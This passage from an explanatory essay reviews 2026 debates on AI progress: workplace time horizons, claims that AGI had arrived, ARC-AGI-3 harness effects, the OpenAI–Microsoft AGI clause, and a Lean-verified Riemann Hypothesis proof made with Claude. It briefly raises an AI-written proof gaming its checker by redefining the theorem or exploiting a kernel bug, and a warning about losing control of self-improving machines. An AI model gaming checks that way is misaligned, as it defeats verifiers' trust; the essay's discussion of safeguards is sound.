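The size of the gap matters less than it seems, because a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, as Naam himself notes. He also acknowledges that AI 2027 expected a gap, and its parameters include one. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but he required ten years on METR's scale, 20 times as long. A gap of 33 times is less than one doubling beyond that. Part of the gap also disappears if an expert doing familiar work needs only a tenth of the time that METR recorded.

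Naam's other finding would be more damaging to AI 2027 if it holds up. He reports that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew dramatically more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the scenario would predict. If the workplace horizon merely lagged by a fixed factor, it would reach any given level a few years late. If it grows more slowly, the gap keeps widening:

| Doubling time of the workplace horizon | Time from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours |
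|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.1 years |
| 4 months | 4.3 years |
| 7 months | 7.5 years |
| 12 months | 13 years |

If the horizon doubles every four months, it should have doubled only once between June and October, and a change in the kind of work staff gave to AI could hide one doubling. People tend to hand over harder and vaguer tasks as they come to trust a system, which lowers its success rate on tasks of a given length even while it improves. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports. Naam's adjustments deal with some of these problems, but a longer series measured with a single method would be much better evidence.

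His figures still support Narayanan and Kapoor's important point that a high benchmark score can go with modest results at work. They do not show that AI has stopped improving or that it is failing to speed up research. A system that reliably does 16-minute tasks can help a company a lot if the company runs thousands of these tasks at once and people check the results.

### What to look for in 2027

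OpenAI's workplace figures would be especially informative if the company keeps publishing them on the same basis. From 16 minutes in the autumn of 2026, the 80% horizon would grow in a year to about four and a half hours if it doubled every 89 days, two hours if it doubled every four months, and half an hour if it doubled once. A result of several hours would greatly weaken Naam's objection, while half an hour would suggest that METR's trend describes test tasks better than it describes research.

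The pace of research is a more direct test of AI 2027, which predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI can do all of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles to hold it back. If companies automated most of their research in 2027 and progress became three or four times as fast without a matching rise in computing power, that would be strong evidence for AI 2027. If progress stayed below twice its earlier rate despite the automation, the obstacles would seem as hard to overcome as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if companies let evaluators publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic had METR remove.

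Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not forecast geopolitical events such as elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple software. Anyone can test this without access to a company's data by having both sides record their forecasts before the votes are counted.

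## The claims of 2026 that artificial general intelligence has arrived

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology set a high standard for strong AGI in their joint statement. Using lower standards, several people announced during 2026 that AGI already existed. Four academics made the most careful case, published in Nature in February. Company executives made much shorter cases in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

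### The argument in Nature

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote the Nature commentary "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiment with Jones.) The four began with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They explained this as having enough breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth, meaning doing well in those fields.

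They used clear cases to decide how much is enough. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, although it does arithmetic better than anyone. They admit that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes.

In describing the commentary for the University of California San Diego, Johnson lists three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several subjects, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that nobody requires a person to reach the third.

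The main argument is that it is unfair to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. People credit one another with general intelligence after some conversation and a few solved problems, without looking inside anyone's head. Most people would fail the expert tier, so denying general intelligence to a machine that passes it looks like prejudice.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, disputes this in the discussion at Daily Nous. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, he says, but not after learning that somebody has been stocking the shop with imitations. In the same way, an answer is better evidence of intelligence when we know that it came from an unaided person. This is a sound point, because abilities tend to come together in people, so someone who can explain a proof can usually also plan a journey and admit when they do not know something. A machine may have one of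 these abilities without the others, so each needs its own test.

Maudlin also argues that a look-up table with a stored answer for every possible question could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He considers it irrelevant that the table would be larger than the visible universe. Like the Chinese room, the example separates good answers from intelligence, but it is less helpful for judging actual machines, which could not store so many answers.

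Chen and colleagues answered many objections, and other philosophers at Daily Nous found several of the answers too quick:

| Objection to calling language models intelligent | Answer in the commentary | Difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases | A professor can usually say where her knowledge is thin |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances differed | The man in Searle's Chinese room could do that without understanding |
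| They have no body | We would call an alien who spoke to us by radio intelligent | Some tasks in the original definition may involve movement |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi only answered questions | Forming goals in new situations may be part of general intelligence |
| They need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | Learning quickly may be part of intelligence |

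The philosopher Daniel Story raised the difficulty about bodies when he noticed that the definition shifts. Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias to expect a machine to do the physical part. They could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, but then they would be claiming less. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a phrase that carries the expectations of a whole industry.

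The last row of the table matters most for what happened later in the year. The chess comparison works if intelligence is the skill someone ends up with, but if it is the ability to pick up new skills, the master who needed only one year is more intelligent.

### Could a simulation meet the definition?

The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy Chen and colleagues' definition. He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that he has found it. The nugget may be gold, but meeting his definition doesn't prove it, because pyrite is yellow too. When Chen and colleagues call a chess program a "narrow" intelligence, they assume that it is intelligent, which their critics deny.

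This is a fair criticism of the commentary, because a list of abilities can't settle whether performance amounts to intelligence. But Feser needs a better test than the commentary's, like the one chemists have for gold. He defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. An examiner can check whether written reasoning is logical. If a machine's proof is valid at every step, Feser has to say the machine only appeared to reason, but his definition provides no way to tell apparent reasoning from real reasoning.

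He thinks no such test is necessary, because computers are designed only to mimic. We know stage magicians aren't doing real magic, however good the trick, because they use sleight of hand. Like Searle, he holds that computers handle symbols without their meanings, so he regards a better program as only a more convincing illusion.

Feser's comparison persuades only readers who already agree with him. Sleight of hand can't be magic because magic, by definition, doesn't work by ordinary means. Intelligence has no such definition, and most scientists believe that brains produce it by ordinary physical means. Feser, who has written a book called *Immortal Souls*, may well reject that belief, and this is his real disagreement with Chen and colleagues. He also says that programs reveal their lack of understanding when someone trips them up, but that programs that stop making the mistake have merely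 become better simulations. These claims are consistent, since he says his point is about concepts and not about the best explanation of the evidence. But then his argument, like Searle's, gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything.

Eryk Salvaggio's objection does depend on evidence. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that companies have turned a philosophical test into a design goal. Engineers train language models to produce text like that of thinking people, and Chen and colleagues then treat the text as a sign of thought. Salvaggio calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it.

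If a thinking author writes a coherent letter 99% of the time and an unthinking system does so 1% of the time, a coherent letter multiplies the odds that its author thinks by 99. If engineers then train the unthinking system until it also succeeds 99% of the time, the letter no longer changes those odds. Fluent conversation was good evidence of thought in 1950, but training systems on human conversation has made it much weaker evidence.

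The argument works less well where something other than a reader's impression decides whether the system has succeeded. Engineers design aeroplanes to fly and then test them by flying them, and nobody thinks this circular. Salvaggio accepts this for programming: "Code runs or doesn't run." The same is true of an olympiad problem. His examples of a machine that consoles a lonely person or writes about police brutality support his argument better, because the user may want someone who has felt something.

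Salvaggio says he is criticising functionalism, but he treats it as a view about behaviour alone. Functionalists who also care how a machine works inside could accept his complaint about outward signs and turn to experiments on a network's inner workings, such as those on Othello. Chen and colleagues rely almost entirely on behaviour, so his complaint is harder for them to answer.

### Familiar tests and unfamiliar tasks

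Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the commentary, briefly in Nature and at more length online. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they complain that Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of AGI. They say that researchers introduced the term for systems that cope flexibly with a wide range of new situations. Success on well-known tests does not establish this ability, they argue, because companies can train a model on questions very like those in the test.

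Quattrociocchi and colleagues' best evidence concerns how people and models judge whether a news source is reliable. The models often reached the same final ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Comparing only the ratings would miss this difference, which matters to anyone relying on them. The economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but such an estimate depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on how capable it is.

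*Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) goes further and holds that AGI is impossible. It argues that audits of benchmarks have seriously undermined the evidence from rising scores. It also rejects the argument that a computer could do whatever a brain does because brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable. Even if both criticisms succeed, they only remove reasons for thinking AGI possible, without showing that it is impossible.

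If ordinary tests fall short because their tasks are familiar, the solution is a test whose tasks nobody has seen before. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs benchmarks, had built such a test.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes, then plan a way to reach the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation therefore counts the actions a player needs, and a model that finishes a level only after long trial and error gets a low score.

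ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that a typical person gets full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

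OpenAI published that article in July because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test. The company blamed the harness, the software around the model. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

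ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores avoid any one company's special settings so that comparisons are fair. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are the scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

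| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort with the Provider Adapter. Most of its failures on the Standard harness therefore probably came from losing track of what it had learned rather than from being unable to work out the games.

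The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those figures come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. Even this overstates Astra's advance over earlier models, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30.2%, roughly half Astra's score.

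The Next Web's title overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with similar settings, so better memory was not enough for the older model. But Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built, so Astra was not the only model that could finish the games with enough help. Both the model and the harness contributed to the results.

The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies. The higher score is arguably more relevant to whether a system can learn new games, because people can remember their earlier thoughts when they are tested. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no information about the games. If it had included hints about their rules, the 99.9% score would be much weaker evidence of that ability. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions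 by keeping good notes.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes people who never finished the level, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of learning efficiency. People were still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough for nearly 1,500 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 per game that ARC Prize paid its players before bonuses.

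This result is evidence against part of the complaint that language models succeed only at familiar tasks, because Astra had to discover the rules as it played. But the games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise the standard after Astra met it. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, said evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking.

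Other measures showed less progress. The Next Web reports that Astra scored the same as the model it replaced on the version of the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index used at the launch. Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch announcement after publishing it, sometimes changing them back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Such changes are a reason to rely on ARC Prize's scores over OpenAI's own.

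### What Brockman and Huang claimed

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross most people's threshold for AGI. He recalled that OpenAI's founders had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all".

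The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and that it makes no difference whether it does this by changing its network or by writing notes. This is the closest he came to a definition. If he is right, the memory a harness supplies counts as part of an AGI, and Astra should be judged by its higher score.

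Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that he credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he promised 400,000 more chips in the same message, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution that day. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot (2026) reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw in the first, and says that both times he sounded as though he was trying to sell chips.

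His first announcement, in March, came days after researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure progress towards AGI. One of them was Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term in the early 2000s (Fortune, 2026). Some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider AGI impossible to define or measure.

### Comparing Astra with published criteria

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus referred instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had published at the end of 2024 as the terms of a bet about AI in 2027. They agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

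Many adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of a new video game in a few hours. Others, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases or writing more than 10,000 lines of reliable code, need professional skill. Three of the tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

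Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had also helped write a definition of AGI that requires only the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The accusation is partly fair. Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work, so a system needs at least one such achievement to reach eight, and hardly any educated adult has one. Marcus can choose whichever of his two standards suits him. But he published both before Astra existed, so anyone can check Astra against either.

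In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, observes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have never agreed on a test. It compares Astra's results with many of the tests they have proposed. One is the coffee test of Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Another, from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid for.

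Astra has results relevant to some of these proposals, but nobody has directly tested it on others. OpenAI's own figures also vary widely by type of work. They include 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. An average of these figures would be of little use to an employer, since a company that needs to automate work can't make up for failures there with good results in mathematics.

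The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different machines. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The disclosure was evidence of what OpenAI could build, but it did not show that Astra could have found the proof.

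### Claims about later models

By November, the debate was about newer models. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. By this standard, he judges the model "almost" AGI.

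Mollick gave Fable unusually varied tasks. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours, and wrote six games that worked the first time. He also told it to start a business that would earn 20,000 dollars a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable considered 22 ideas, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for people who sell equipment for parks and water projects. This shows initiative, but only paying customers could show that the business was good. Mollick finds that Fable's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

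On 22 November, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude, Elon Musk made the stronger claim that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote more cautiously that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he used the claim to warn that people could lose control of self-improving machines, and that he urged the industry to change course.

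Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Musk's announcement. In a post that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces, he asked why a superintelligence still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, when most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots can't match an eight-year-old either.

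Another user objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours, and a billion hours is still 10,000 times as many. So LeCun is right that people learn to drive from far less experience than these systems. His comparison of results is less fair, because a teenager with 20 hours of lessons can't drive safely in all conditions. Driving and housework are irrelevant to Mollick's definition, which excludes physical work, but they count against Musk if superintelligence means surpassing people at virtually everything.

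### Definitions and money

Not everyone who gave a verdict had stated a standard for it, and several stood to gain from the answer they gave:

| Who | Verdict | Did they state a definition? | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Language models already have general intelligence | Yes, in the same article | They are academics defending a thesis |
| Brockman | OpenAI has reached AGI, in his personal view | No | He is president of the company that sells Astra |
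| Huang | AGI has arrived | No | His company sells the chips |
| ARC Prize | Makes no claim that Astra is AGI | Yes, and it had said beforehand that a perfect score would not be proof | It designs the tests, and will need new ones |
| Marcus | AGI has not arrived | Yes, before Astra's release | He has a bet and a long public record on the question |
| Mollick | Fable 5.2 is almost AGI | Yes, at the start of his article | He writes popular books about AI |
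| Musk | Superintelligence has arrived | No | He owns an AI company |

People with a stake in whether artificial general intelligence has arrived may still be right, and critics have reputations to protect too. Whatever their motives, people who state a definition can be held to it. Readers can test Mollick's verdict by looking for computer tasks at which most experts still beat Fable, but they have no comparable way to test Huang's.

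Prominent people are also a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey shows that scepticism was widespread among researchers in early 2025, but the question was about scaling alone, and they answered it well before Astra, so it can't show what they would think of Astra.

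### When a contract depends on AGI

For several years, the definition of AGI was worth a great deal of money to Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019, OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft only up to the arrival of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

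This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would keep Microsoft from getting its most valuable systems. Microsoft had the opposite interest. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about 100 billion dollars in profit. Accountants can apply this test without a theory of the mind. But a company could meet it with a collection of narrow products, or miss it with a highly intelligent system that was too expensive to run.

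In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Such a declaration would affect Microsoft's rights less than before, because its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

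Like everyone who argued about Astra, the panel would have had to choose between a definition like Mollick's and one like Marcus's, and billions of dollars would have depended on its choice. By September 2026, the companies seem to have removed the problem by taking AGI out of the contract. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that he thought the definition was gone from the Microsoft agreement, and Brockman did not correct him. If it was gone, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without changing what OpenAI owed to Microsoft.

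## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Whether Astra or Fable counts as AGI depends on the definition used, but a mathematical proof can be judged more firmly because each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof as correct.

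### What Riemann conjectured

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any given size. For the first trillion whole numbers it predicts about 37.6 billion primes, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that it misses by 38,262. If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the formula never misses by much. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the error for numbers up to x would then be less than √x × ln x / (8π) once x passes 2,657. For a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million.

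Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture differently in 1859, in terms of the zeta function. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains that this function adds up 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, and that Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. (Where the sum has no finite value, mathematicians use a standard extension of it.) The function equals zero when s is −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to show. Riemann conjectured that at every other zero, the real part of s is 1/2.

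Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes. If a zero's real part is *a*, its ripple grows roughly like xᵃ. When x is a trillion, x^0.5 is a million but x^0.6 is about 16 million, so a single zero with real part above 0.5 would eventually make the formula much less accurate.

Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for the first ten trillion zeros, according to a Clay Mathematics Institute summary quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*. But there are infinitely many zeros, so brute force of the kind Deep Blue used in chess could never have proved the hypothesis, though it could have refuted it by finding an exception.

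### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results that lead to the main one). Alpöge's note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Many news outlets repeated this figure, but three days later he said it had been a joke. In the same post, quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he conceded, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

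The announcement came the day after Anthropic began trading on the stock market. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. His employer stood to gain from the claim, as Nvidia did from Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI. But Huang offered nothing to check, while anyone with a powerful enough computer could run Alpöge's code.

### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

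Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, had published four questions about AI-written Lean proofs eight days earlier. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them. Does the theorem written in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code compile? Does it really prove that theorem, and not an altered version? And does it take advantage of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step against fixed logical rules? On 21 November the Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, its library of mathematics, answered all four in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in English.

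The first question needs human judgement because a computer cannot determine what Riemann meant. Alpöge's final theorem uses the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version more than a year earlier, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and volunteers read the definitions again after the announcement.

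Dozens of people then reported that the code compiled and that they had obtained the same exported proof, which answered the second question. Compiling took 21 hours even on a powerful cloud computer.

The third question matters because an author could redefine the zeta function as something that never equals zero, which would make the theorem true but worthless. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Maier adds that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a search found no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof.

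The remaining worry was a bug in the kernel, because Lean has had bugs before. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Several of these programs accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All of them checked an exported copy that contained no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could have interfered with the checks.

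Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, and Buzzard was waiting for one of them, the full run of a tool called Comparator. A shorter version of the proof has since passed Comparator. The hypothesis would remain unproved only if experts had misread Mathlib's definition or several independently written checkers shared a flaw. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who documented the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was approximately zero.

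Alpöge also claimed a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. His code proves it for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. Many mathematicians apply the name to wider families of functions, which the code doesn't cover.

### Why a checker matters so much to a language model

In July, Buzzard had told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof needs hundreds of steps, and language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding but empty text. His view is also consistent with the arithmetic behind the Tower of Hanoi failures, in which small error rates compound over many steps. If a model got each of 819,000 theorems right 99.99% of the time, it would have almost no chance of getting them all right. Even at 99.9999%, the chance would be only 44%.

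Lean removes this obstacle by rejecting faulty steps, so the model can try again until each one passes. The proof therefore shows that a model prone to slips and filler can still produce an extremely long and correct argument when something reliable catches its mistakes, but it is not evidence that Claude has stopped making slips or writing filler.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers soon tried to shorten the proof. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest developed the tools it needed, including established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything the main theorems didn't use would have shortened the code by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

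On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two complete rewrites. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the more readable one at about 300,000 lines and the compact one at about 76,000, without comments or blank lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced the next day that he had finished checking the compact version and that the software had found no errors. Sutherland's separate checks also succeeded. An ordinary computer can build the new version in one or two hours.

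Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and condensed it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the Lean and the documentation, and people gave direction and advice.

The rewrite shows that most of the original length came from untidy writing and roundabout reasoning. It also bears on the complaint by Krakauer and colleagues that language models do not do "more with less", because Claude found a much shorter argument, though only after people asked for one.

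A shorter proof is not necessarily readable. IT之家 estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 written pages, but that depends on a figure of 250,000 pages that Alpöge had made up. A better guide to the written length is the explanation of the main ideas that Rubinstein is writing with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several steps.

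### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The only detailed account of how the two divided the work comes from Alpöge. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces much of it. Alpöge chose the approach, which derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting.

Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number N of solutions to an equation. It uses a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, with each zero repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most D/m. However, recognising repeated zeros requires differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers in a way that would make the method work for them.

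Alpöge wrote that he guided the work towards a setting in which a chain of transformations, called theta lifts, could replace the repeats. Claude then proposed a chain of about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or around a million links when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He said there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

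Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* cites a footnote in which the mathematician says he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. His description of them came from a machine-written summary and, he warned, "might make zero sense". He also works for the company that sells Claude. Even his generous account describes an expert choosing the direction and a model supplying steps he could not, so neither could claim the whole proof. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted these months of guided work with OpenAI's results from October, most of which came from a single prompt.

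### What checking leaves open

Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Mint (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Mathematicians already believed the hypothesis was true and mainly wanted to learn why, but so far they have a correct proof that they do not yet fully understand. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, as saying that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

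The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a certificate from Lean is not enough. In early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

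On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a separate 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and Brian Conrad had already spent months reading it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Masullo says it is far from ready, so it does not yet count as a second proof. Experts could read Masullo's argument but after months had not settled whether it was right, whereas computers had confirmed Alpöge's proof within days, although nobody could follow it.

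### Six months of mathematical results

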